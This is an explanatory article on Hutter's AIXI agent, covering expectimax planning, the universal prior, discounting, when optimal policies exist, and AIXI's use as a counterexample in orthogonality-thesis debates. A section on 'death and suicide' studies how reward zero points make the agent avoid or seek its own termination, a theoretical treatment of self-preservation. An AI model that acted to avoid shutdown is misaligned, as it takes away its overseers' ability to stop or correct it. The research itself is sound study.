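# AIXI as an existence proof for agents that maximise the expected value of any goal

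## What is AIXI claimed to prove?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It learns from what happens, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The definition does not specify what the rewards are for. An existence proof is an argument that something with stated properties exists, usually made by specifying an example. Philosophers and AI researchers cite AIXI as an existence proof for a supremely capable agent with any given goal.

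AIXI combines decision theory, which picks out the best action when the true probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which yields predictions when they are unknown. Hutter joined the two in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) to address the problem of "unknown goal and environment". Hutter argued that the result was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but conceded in the same abstract that no computer could run it. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2004, also cited as 2005) gives a book-length treatment. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) is a gentler textbook that also covers practical approximations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, still treats AIXI as the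 best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledges that it has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### Agent, environment and value

The model consists of an agent and an environment that interact in cycles. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes each cycle as follows. The agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns a percept, made up of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Only actions and percepts pass between the two. Hutter pictures them as two machines joined by a pair of tapes, each with a work tape that the other cannot read.

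Suppose a commuter goes to work each morning by bus or by bicycle. A punctual bus is worth 10 points, a late bus 0, and the bicycle always 6.5. The bus company is new, and the commuter thinks it equally likely to be good, with buses on time nine mornings in ten, or poor, with buses on time three mornings in ten. The chance of a punctual bus is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the bus has an expected reward of 6 points and the bicycle is the better choice for a single morning.

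Over two mornings, the commuter does better to take the bus first, then take it again if it was on time and cycle if it was late. A punctual first bus raises the probability that the company is good from 0.5 to 0.75, and the expected reward of a second ride to 7.5. A late one lowers that probability to 0.125, so the commuter cycles instead, for 6.5. The expected reward is 6 on the first morning and 0.6 × 7.5 + 0.4 × 6.5 = 7.1 on the second, a total of 13.1, against 13 for cycling twice. The first ride is worth taking because it helps the commuter choose better on the second morning. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AIXI, which explores only when it expects exploring to bring more reward later and needs no separate bonus for novelty.

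The value of a policy is a total of this kind. For a policy π in an environment μ it is the expected sum of rewards,

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_1 r_1 + \gamma_2 r_2 + \gamma_3 r_3 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and the weights $\gamma_t$ discount the future, so that the sum stays finite even for an endless life. To maximise expected value is to follow the policy for which this number is highest. An agent that does not know its environment averages the value over the candidates, as the commuter did with the two bus companies. The weights matter. If the commuter counts the second morning at 80 per cent, cycling twice comes out ahead by 11.70 to 11.68. No discounting scheme is uniquely correct, so whoever specifies the agent has to choose one.

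### Programs as hypotheses

The commuter had two hypotheses, but AIXI has infinitely many, one for every environment that a program could generate, so its definition must include a way to divide probability among programs. It uses a universal Turing machine to do this. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules, and a universal one can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. A laptop with unlimited memory would qualify. A program on such a machine is a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits. Short programs can produce regular data. For example, a few lines of code can print a record of a million mornings on which the bus is alternately punctual and late. A record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program about as long as the record itself.

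AIXI's starting weights, known as the universal prior, halve with every extra bit of program length, so an environment with a short description gets far more weight than one with a long description. These lengths depend on which universal machine one picks. Genewein and colleagues note that switching machines changes the lengths by at most a constant, since any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size, but they add that the choice may matter in practice.

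### The free slot for the goal

A chess example shows why people read a result about goals into AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that receives +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and 0 at all other times. If the two signs are reversed, the same formula describes an agent that plays to lose, with exactly the same powers of prediction and planning. If the reward comes from a paperclip counter instead, the formula describes an agent that makes paperclips. The design is goal-agnostic, meaning that one can replace the goal without changing anything else. The change happens outside the formula, in the person or device that issues the rewards. AIXI has to learn from experience which actions bring reward, just as it has to learn the rules of chess.

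Stuart Armstrong makes this argument explicit in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards an agent when the world is as the goal requires and withholds reward otherwise. AIXI is, in theory, the best agent at maximising reward signals, and it works with any such signal. So for every measurable goal there is, in theory, an agent that pursues it as well as any agent could. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the setup can encode "essentially arbitrary tasks", but they point out that standard AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward. They extend it to other utility functions, which score whole histories and need not be sums of rewards.

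The claim is that a maximally capable agent can be defined for any reward, because AIXI's definition accepts any reward. "Maximally capable" here means that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. "Any reward" is also not obviously the same as "any goal", since Armstrong's pairing works only for measurable goals, and he explicitly sets aside the difficulties of measurement.

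### The orthogonality thesis

The claim matters mainly because it bears on a larger dispute about intelligence and motivation. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of one side: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

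The claim depends heavily on the meaning of "intelligence", which Bostrom uses for instrumental rationality, that is, skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Some philosophers think rationality also includes things like sensitivity to moral reasons, so they might not call an agent fully rational if it used great skill only to count grains of sand. Bostrom doesn't need to call such an agent rational, because he is interested in what it would do. AIXI fits his definition closely because it consists only of prediction and planning.

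The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex to work with and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

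In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry for AI alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, if a goal such as making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent optimises it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form with aliens who pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and according to the strong form an agent that simply wants paperclips could be at least as good at it. The thesis does not cover intractable goals, such as arranging the quantum state of the universe so that a certain cryptographic function of it comes out as zero. The strong form would fail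 if, say, an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only by having a blind spot that also made it less intelligent.

Opponents of this view think that sufficient intelligence must lead to particular goals, a kind of claim Yudkowsky calls "inevitablist". One such claim is that any AI, however people build it, will end up pursuing only its own survival. Another is that a paperclip maker would reflect on its goal, find it stupid and come to value all sapient life. Armstrong found such views in print. András Kornai's approach to AI ethics started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent is committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. Mark Waser proposed that certain moralities are attractors, towards which any AI will tend if it starts under some mild constraints.

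An inevitablist makes a claim about all sufficiently intelligent agents, so a single counterexample defeats it. AIXI is used as that counterexample. Yudkowsky (2015) lists the orthogonality thesis among the things that AIXI illustrates. In the later entry, he argues that since formulas exist for agents that optimise any given goal, claims about what every possible mind must do are "clearly false for these particular agents".

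### Three grades of existence

Whether the counterexample succeeds depends on what it means for an agent to exist. An agent is definable if it has a mathematical specification. It is computable if some program implements it. It is physically realisable if that program can run with the matter and time available in our universe. Proving that an agent has one of these properties does not prove that it has the next.

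Logicians have long known that a function can be definable without being computable. For example, one function takes the value 1 for every program that eventually stops and 0 for every program that runs for ever, and Turing proved that no program computes it. *Unbounded analysis*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, uses the history of computer chess to illustrate the gap between computable and realisable. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal moves. The tree is finite, because a game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so perfect play is computable, but it is far beyond any machine. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 47 years later, after several new ideas, it played very strong chess, but not the perfect chess Shannon had described.

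The last grade depends on physical limits. Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and upper bounds on how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite region can hold. These limits apply to every machine, whatever its goal.

AIXI can be defined mathematically but not computed. Leike and Hutter (2017) proved in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that no program's successive guesses are sure to settle on AIXI's choices, even given unlimited time. Programs can, however, settle on the choices of policies whose value is arbitrarily close to AIXI's. Hutter had earlier constructed a computable variant, AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs that the agent considers. Its computing time is on the order of t · 2^l, where l is the maximum length in bits and t is the time limit,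 so each extra bit of length doubles the computing time.

An inevitablist whose claim covers all conceivable minds therefore has to answer AIXI directly. If the claim covers only minds that could run on real hardware, the inevitablist can accept the definition of AIXI but deny that the goal can still be chosen freely in machines of feasible size. Yudkowsky replies that there is no known reason why agents that maximise worthwhile happiness should have feasible counterparts while paperclip maximisers have none. This reply challenges inevitablists to give such a reason, but it is not a proof. AIXI supports the strong form of the thesis less than the weak form, because the strong form concerns how hard an agent is to build, and a formula that no program can compute gives little information about how much harder one agent is to build than another.

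Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible. He adds there that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for people who already knew how to build the intelligence.

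## How does AIXI choose an action?

AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life, works out the best response to everything that might happen on the way, and takes the first step of the best plan. It gets the probabilities from a weighted collection of all the programs that fit its experience. Hutter builds the formula by starting with an agent that knows its environment, then replacing the known environment with this collection.

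### When the environment is known

Suppose the environment is a known, deterministic program and the agent lives for m steps. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, there are finitely many ways to behave, so one can try each against the program, add up the rewards and choose the one with the highest total. Hutter considers this problem trivial because the environment is completely known.

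If the environment is random and the agent knows only the probabilities, it has to plan for every percept that might come back. The calculation runs backwards from the last step. Write h for the history, a for an action, e for a percept, r for the reward in that percept, and μ(e | h, a) for the probability that environment μ returns e after history h and action a. The value of playing as well as possible from h onwards is

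$$V^*_\mu(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \left[\, r + V^*_\mu(hae) \,\right] \mu(e \mid h, a),$$

where hae is the history extended by a and e, and the value after step m is zero. At the last step the rule simply picks the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it adds to each possible reward the value of the situation that would follow, which it has already worked out. Carrying this back to the present gives a number for each action now available, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. Written out in full for step k, the rule is

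$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \mu(e_k \dots e_m \mid h, a_k \dots a_m).$$

Here "max" is the largest value that any action achieves, and "arg max" is the action that achieves it. Each Σ adds up the results for all possible percepts, and the factor μ at the end weights them by probability, which makes each sum an average. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. It resembles the search in a classic chess program, except that chance determines the percepts, whereas an opponent chooses the replies in chess.

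The order of the operations matters because a "max" to the right of a Σ represents a choice the agent makes after seeing the percept. The commuter in the earlier example could expect 13.1 points only because they could see what happened with the first morning's bus before choosing how to travel on the second. If they had to choose for both mornings in advance, their best plan would be to cycle twice, for 13 points.

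The rule also needs to add up rewards to the end. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives a reward only when it wins a game, so an agent that maximised only its next reward would have no basis for choosing most of its moves. Rewarding it for captured pieces as well would not be enough, because it would still look only one move ahead.

The expectimax rule uses the agent's whole history, so a percept may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago. The rule does not assume that the present situation looks like any earlier one. Many learning methods rely on the Markov assumption, which holds that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the future. Aslanides (2017) notes in *AIXIjs* that Q-learning, a standard method, needs this assumption to converge. When the whole history counts, no situation ever occurs twice. Hutter's example is an agent with a video camera,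 a life of about 2^32 steps and some 2^65,536 possible pairs of action and percept, which could never learn its world by trying everything.

### When the environment is unknown

Solomonoff had already dealt with unknown probabilities in the case of pure prediction, where the predictor watches a sequence of symbols and cannot influence it. Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine U with the results of fair coin tosses. The tosses spell out any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ. The probability that the machine's output begins with the string x is therefore

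$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x\ast} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To find the probability of the next symbol, one divides M for the longer string by M for the shorter. Hutter traces the two ideas in this formula to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

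Solomonoff proved that these predictions improve quickly when a computable source produces the bits. The error at each step is the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. According to the bound that Hutter gives, the expected errors over all time add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, give or take a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, that is roughly 350 over an endless sequence, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

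An agent also acts, so its hypotheses have to be programs that take actions as input and return percepts. Such a program q may use only the actions taken so far when it produces a percept, since the environment cannot react to actions that are still to come. Weighting each program by 2^−ℓ(q) gives a mixture of all computable environments, which the literature writes as ξ. Putting ξ where μ stood, and splitting each percept into its observation o and reward r, gives AIXI in the one-line form that Hutter uses:

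$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \dots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Everything to the left of the last sum is the same planner used when the environment is known. The last sum supplies the probabilities. It adds up the weights of every program that, given the agent's real actions so far and the imagined actions from step k to step m, would return exactly the real percepts so far followed by the imagined ones. A program that gets any past percept wrong is permanently excluded from the sum, and this is the only learning AIXI does. The remaining weights don't need to be rescaled to add up to one, because rescaling would multiply the value of every action by the same factor.

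These programs contain no randomness, but the mixture still covers noisy environments. It represents a fair coin as a family of programs that share the same rules but end in different extra bits, which determine how the tosses land. Each toss rules out half of the family, whichever way it lands, so the family predicts heads with probability one half. The late bus lowered the commuter's confidence in the company in the same way. The bus is on time in nine tenths of the programs for a good company, measured by weight, and a late bus rules those programs out.

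The mixture can also be written directly in terms of probabilities. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) give each environment ν a starting weight w_ν and define ξ as the weighted sum of all the environments. Each weight is then multiplied by the probability that ν gave to what happened, which is Bayes' rule without the rescaling. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. AIXI is therefore optimal by definition in the sense described earlier, where the average is weighted by the agent's own prior. The literature calls this Bayes-optimality.

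History rules out only the programs that are wrong about what the agent has seen. If two programs make the same correct predictions about the bus but different predictions about the bicycle, neither is ruled out while the commuter keeps taking the bus. ξ's predictions converge to the truth for the actions AIXI takes, but Hutter points out that choosing well also requires good predictions for the actions it doesn't take, and convergence does not guarantee those.

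### A world with two colours

In a small example of the whole calculation, the agent has two actions, A and B, and two possible observations, red and blue. It lives for two steps, does not discount, and considers only two programs. In the short program, which is 2 bits long, A produces red and B produces blue. The long program, at 3 bits, swaps the colours. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

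Suppose red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives 0, and the agent starts with A. With probability 2/3 it sees red and gets 1. That rules out the long program, so the agent repeats A and gets another 1. With probability 1/3 it sees blue and gets 0, but it now knows the long program is true, so it switches to B and gets 1. The value of starting with A is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. The other cases work the same way.

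| Colour that pays | First action | Total if the short program is true | Total if the long program is true | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Red | B | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Blue | A | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Blue | B | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |

The agent starts with A when red is rewarded. If blue is rewarded instead, the two values swap and the agent starts with B. Only the numbers attached to the colours change from row to row. The probabilities of the two programs and the search through actions and colours stay the same, and the agent is exactly as good at getting blue as at getting red.

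### The value of finding out

In this world any first action reveals which program is true, so the agent never has to give up reward to learn. That changes if we add a third action, C. Suppose C shows grey and gives a reward of 0.7 whichever program is true, and red again gives 1. With one step left, C is the best choice, because A has an expected reward of only 2/3. With two steps left, taking C twice gives 1.4, while starting with A gives an expected total of 5/3, or about 1.67. Starting with A lowers the expected reward on the first step by 1/30, but guarantees a reward of 1 on the second step instead of 0.7.

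AIXI can explore without a bonus for novelty because its search follows each possible colour separately, and a different program remains consistent with the observations on each branch. If C gave a reward above 5/6, taking it twice would give more than 5/3, so the agent would choose C both times and never learn what A does.

Planning with the whole mixture also differs from acting on the single best hypothesis. Aslanides compared the two in a simulated maze where the agent had to find a tile that dispensed reward. One agent always acted on the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out, measuring simplicity by closeness to the starting point. It checked the tiles one by one, row after row. The agent that planned with the mixture explored where the mixture assigned significant value.

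### Learning what pays

The coloured world simplifies AIXI by fixing in advance which colour gives reward and telling the agent. In AIXI, the reward arrives as part of the percept, so every program in the mixture has to predict rewards as well as observations. Genewein and colleagues describe each hypothesis as a rule for how the world changes combined with a rule for how it rewards the agent.

The example comes closer to AIXI if each of the two programs is split into two equally likely versions, one in which red brings the reward and one in which blue does. The expected reward of the first step is now 1/2 for either action. The first colour and the first reward together identify the true program, so the agent is certain to get a reward of 1 in the second step. Both actions are worth 3/2, compared with 5/3 for an agent that knows from the start which colour brings the reward. Leike and Hutter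 allow the agent to break such ties in any way, and in this example it chooses A.

If we place one copy of this agent in a world that rewards red and another in a world that rewards blue, both copies take A first, because they can behave differently only after they receive different percepts. A bias in the prior would affect both copies in the same way. If programs that reward red had twice the weight of programs that reward blue, both copies would start with A as their best chance of seeing red, even though one of them gets no reward for red.

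AIXI's goal is therefore specified in the environment. The agents in the table have their payoffs built in, so they are closer to the agents with utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter describe.

### How far ahead to look

The one-line formula includes the last step, m, which the agent cannot learn from experience. Hutter calls the choice of horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the agent counts rewards, the only significant arbitrariness in the model. If the designer knows how many steps the agent will run, m should equal that number. Designers seldom know it, since people tend to keep an agent running for as long as it does well.

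Discounting removes the need for a fixed end. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) contains the general form. The value of taking action a after history h, at step t, is

$$V^*_\xi(ha) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e} \left[ \gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V^*_\xi(hae) \right] \xi(e \mid h, a),$$

where Γ_t is the sum of all the discount weights γ from step t onwards. Dividing by Γ_t turns the total into a weighted average, so that values stay between 0 and 1 if rewards do.

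This form also determines how AIXI treats a program that stops producing output. Because some programs do stop, ξ is only a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. The missing probability contributes nothing to the sum, so the agent in effect counts the end of its experience as zero reward for ever. That is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best possible if they lie between −1 and 0. Leike and Hutter note that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in an environment whose probabilities add up to one. In the mixture it can change the policy, so the person who sets the rewards has to choose the zero point carefully.

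The simplest discount multiplies the weight by a fixed factor γ at every step, which suits an agent that survives each step with probability γ. Kim and Lee define the discount's effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining weights are small enough to ignore. With γ = 0.99, all steps after the 459th together carry less than one per cent of the total weight. The value of γ also affects how much the agent explores. In the world with the grey action, the agent starts with A only if γ is greater than 1/9.

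Any fixed discount factor sets a time scale that someone must choose. Hutter considers weights that fall as a power of the step number, so that the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, and remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about as many years as they have already lived. He prefers a weight of 2^−K(k) for step k, where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants a more impatient agent can make the rewards themselves shrink over time.

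An agent that knows its environment perfectly can still end up with no reward if it neither discounts future rewards nor has a last step. Hutter describes a job in which n days of unbroken work earn n² days of holiday, so 10 days of work earn 100 days of holiday. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent with 110 days to live maximises its total reward by working for 10 days and then resting for 100. An agent that lives for ever can always earn a longer holiday by working one more day, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero.

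## For which goals does an optimal agent exist?

Some goals have no optimal policy. If a worker wants the longest possible holiday and each day of work earns a longer one, working one more day before stopping is always better, but never stopping means no holiday at all. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value, and no policy fits this definition if every policy has a better one, just as no number is the largest number below 1. So an optimal agent is guaranteed to exist only if the goal meets some conditions.

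### Bounded rewards and summable weights

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proved that an optimal policy exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

The proof treats policies as points in a space, where the later two policies first disagree, the closer they are. Close policies have nearly the same value, because only rewards after the first disagreement can differ, and since the weights are summable, the weights on those late rewards add up to little.

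The space is also compact, which here means that any infinite list of policies contains a sublist that converges to a single policy. There are only finitely many ways to behave at the first step, so infinitely many policies on the list must share one of them. Of those, infinitely many must also agree at the second step, and so on. The behaviour shared at each step defines the limiting policy. If the values of the policies on the list climb towards the highest value that policies can approach, the limiting policy has exactly that value, so it is optimal.

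This argument does not depend on what the rewards are for. Leike and Hutter apply it to every environment in AIXI's class, which includes the mixture ξ. AIXI therefore exists for every reward scheme that meets the conditions, although more than one policy may fit the definition.

### Continuous utility functions

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to an agent that keeps the same mixture of programs but maximises the expected score that a utility function gives to whole histories. The main condition is that this function must be continuous, meaning that as a history unfolds, the gap between the best and worst scores it could still end up with shrinks towards zero.

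A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because the rewards still to come carry less and less weight. Any score that depends only on the first thousand steps is also continuous, however complicated it is. Bostrom's agent that calculates the digits of pi for ever has a continuous utility function if each new digit counts half as much as the one before.

Much the same argument shows that optimal policies exist for these goals. The space of histories is also compact, so for a continuous utility function there is a single step after which what happens later in any history can change its utility by at most, say, a thousandth. Policies that agree up to that step therefore have nearly the same value, and the rest of the proof still works.

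Wyeth and Hutter also give a case with no optimal policy. An agent can act or wait at each step, and rewards are not discounted. If it first acts at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, and it never receives anything else. Acting later always earns more. For example, acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Policies that wait longer and longer have values that approach 1, but they converge to the policy of waiting for ever, which earns 0. The utility function is not continuous, since an agent that has waited a million steps may still end up with 0 or with almost 1.

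Discounting restores an optimum. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the agent does best by acting at step 4.

An agent that looks only a short way ahead, instead of discounting, can put off acting forever. In almost the same environment, Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that always counts the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything later. At every step it plans to wait once more and then act, so it never acts. A best plan exists at each step, but the agent abandons it at the next. They proved that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment only if the weights it uses later are proportional to the ones it started with. An agent that keeps one fixed sequence of weights throughout its life, as AIXI does, meets this condition.

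A continuous utility function is sufficient for an optimal policy to exist, but not necessary. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent ever presses a certain button and 0 if it never does. This function is not continuous, but if the agent can press the button now, doing so is optimal.

### Goals without an upper limit

A continuous utility function on a compact space is bounded. This excludes some ordinary-sounding goals, such as valuing every additional paperclip as much as the last, without limit.

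De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, showed that such goals fail badly in combination with a universal prior. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives some probability to every computable environment, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's description. A prior that halves with every extra bit of program length meets this condition.
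- Utility depends only on the endless sequence of percepts.
- Utility is "computably unbounded", which means that a program can read the beginning of a percept sequence and guarantee a minimum utility for everything that could follow, and that these guarantees exceed any number one cares to name.

If utility is unbounded above in this sense, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Either way, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

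The reason is that short programs can describe enormous numbers. A program of 1,000 bits starts with a weight of about 1 in 10^301, but it can describe a world in which the agent's percepts show a count of 10^(10^100) paperclips. If utility equals that count, this one hypothesis adds an astronomical amount to the expected utility, and longer programs add more. In general, the utility that programs of a given length can guarantee grows faster than any computable function of the length, while the lower bound on their probability shrinks only at a computable rate. So infinitely many environments each add at least 1 to the sum. De Blanc constructs these environments to match everything the agent has seen so far and to deliver the same percepts whatever it does, so the agent can't rule them out through experience or avoid them by changing its policy.

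An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), gives the sharper result that expected utilities converge for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded.

De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem. One is to shrink the set of hypotheses, but then the agent could no longer learn every computable environment. Another is to use a utility function that no program can compute. For example, if the utility of a percept sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite. Utility could also depend on something other than percepts, which raises the separate question of whether an agent like AIXI can have goals about the world. De Blanc thinks the simplest approach may be to bound the utility function.

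Bounding the utility function changes the goal. Suppose an agent's utility is n, the number of paperclips on a set date, and a designer replaces it with n/(n + 1), which is always below 1. The agent still prefers more paperclips, but its attitude to risk changes. With the original utility, it prefers an even chance of 1,000 paperclips or none to 9 paperclips for certain, because the expected utilities are 500 and 9. With the bounded utility, it prefers the certain 9, because the expected utilities are about 0.5 and 0.9. Dividing by n + 1,000,000 instead would make the agent take the gamble again, and it would treat small numbers of paperclips almost exactly as it did with the original utility. A designer can move the point at which large gambles stop being attractive as far out as they like, but can't remove it.

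### The zero point of reward

Even with bounded rewards, the choice of zero point matters, because AIXI in effect assigns zero reward forever to the probability lost to programs that stop producing percepts. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this lost probability, called the semimeasure loss, as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They proved that every policy has the same value it would have if, instead of dying, the agent entered a permanent state with zero reward.

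An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids actions certain to kill it if all rewards are positive, and takes such an action if all rewards are negative. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment that makes the effect easy to calculate. A safe action pays 1. A risky action pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. An agent that always takes the risky action is paid at step t only if it has survived t risks. Its value is therefore 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the safe action is better.

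Subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the choice. The safe action now gives a reward of −2 and has a value of −2, while the risky action gives a reward of −1 and has a value of −(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = −1/3. If the agent could not die, both values would have fallen by 3 and the choice would have stayed the same. The choice changes because death still gives a reward of 0, which is now the best outcome instead of the worst. A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and lowering its reward to −3 along with the others. The risky action then has a value of 2/3 − 3 = −7/3, so the safe action is better again.

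Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. They suggest that it could instead represent ignorance, because some hypotheses stop making predictions and leave the agent with no idea what comes next. A pessimistic agent would then assume the worst continuation that the set of possible rewards allows. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation is 0 for ever, and the agent behaves as AIXI does. In the perilous environment the lowest possible reward is 1, so the risky action becomes worth 4/3 and beats the safe one.

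| Meaning of lost probability | Possible rewards | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, which pays 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death, which pays 0 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

Under the pessimistic interpretation, shifting every reward by the same amount no longer affects what the agent chooses. But the designer still has to choose an interpretation, and that choice can determine what the agent does. So two designers who rank all endless histories the same way can still specify different agents. To specify the goal fully, a designer must also state how good it is for a history to end.

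AIXI's estimate of the danger also falls as it survives. Each time it takes the risky action and lives, the weight of the perilous environment halves relative to that of a version in which the action never kills, so after ten survivals the relative weight has fallen by a factor of 1,024. No experience can reverse this, because the only evidence for the deadly version would be the agent's own death. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, tends to zero even when the danger is real. It may still believe that other actions, such as walking off a cliff, would kill it, because it gets no evidence that they are safe if it never takes them.

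### What a sum of rewards can express

The standard version of AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, so it also matters which goals such a sum can express. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which states that maximising the expected sum of a received reward covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action. In one example, an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press red in one room and blue in the other, in either arrangement. If both arrangements are optimal, then red and blue must each be optimal in each room, so pressing red in both rooms is also optimal, even though it fails the task. Another task that no Markov reward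 can express is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. When Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, they found inexpressible ones under nearly all the conditions they tried.

These examples exclude, by design, rewards that depend on history. AIXI allows such rewards, so the examples do not limit it. For instance, an environment program can store the direction of the agent's first move and give a reward of 1 for every later move in that direction.

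*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out what the hypothesis requires. It describes a goal as preferences between gambles, each of which assigns probabilities to finite histories. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that such preferences amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two gambles, and transitivity requires that its preferences never form a cycle. Independence requires that an agent that prefers one gamble to another still does so when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. Continuity requires that if gamble B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

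A utility function on histories can be turned into rewards by setting the reward for each step to the change in utility that the step brings. If utility goes from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, the rewards are 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.2. These rewards may depend on the whole history so far. Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom only to make the reward Markov, and the task with two rooms violates that axiom. AIXI doesn't need this axiom, provided that some program can compute the rewards from the history.

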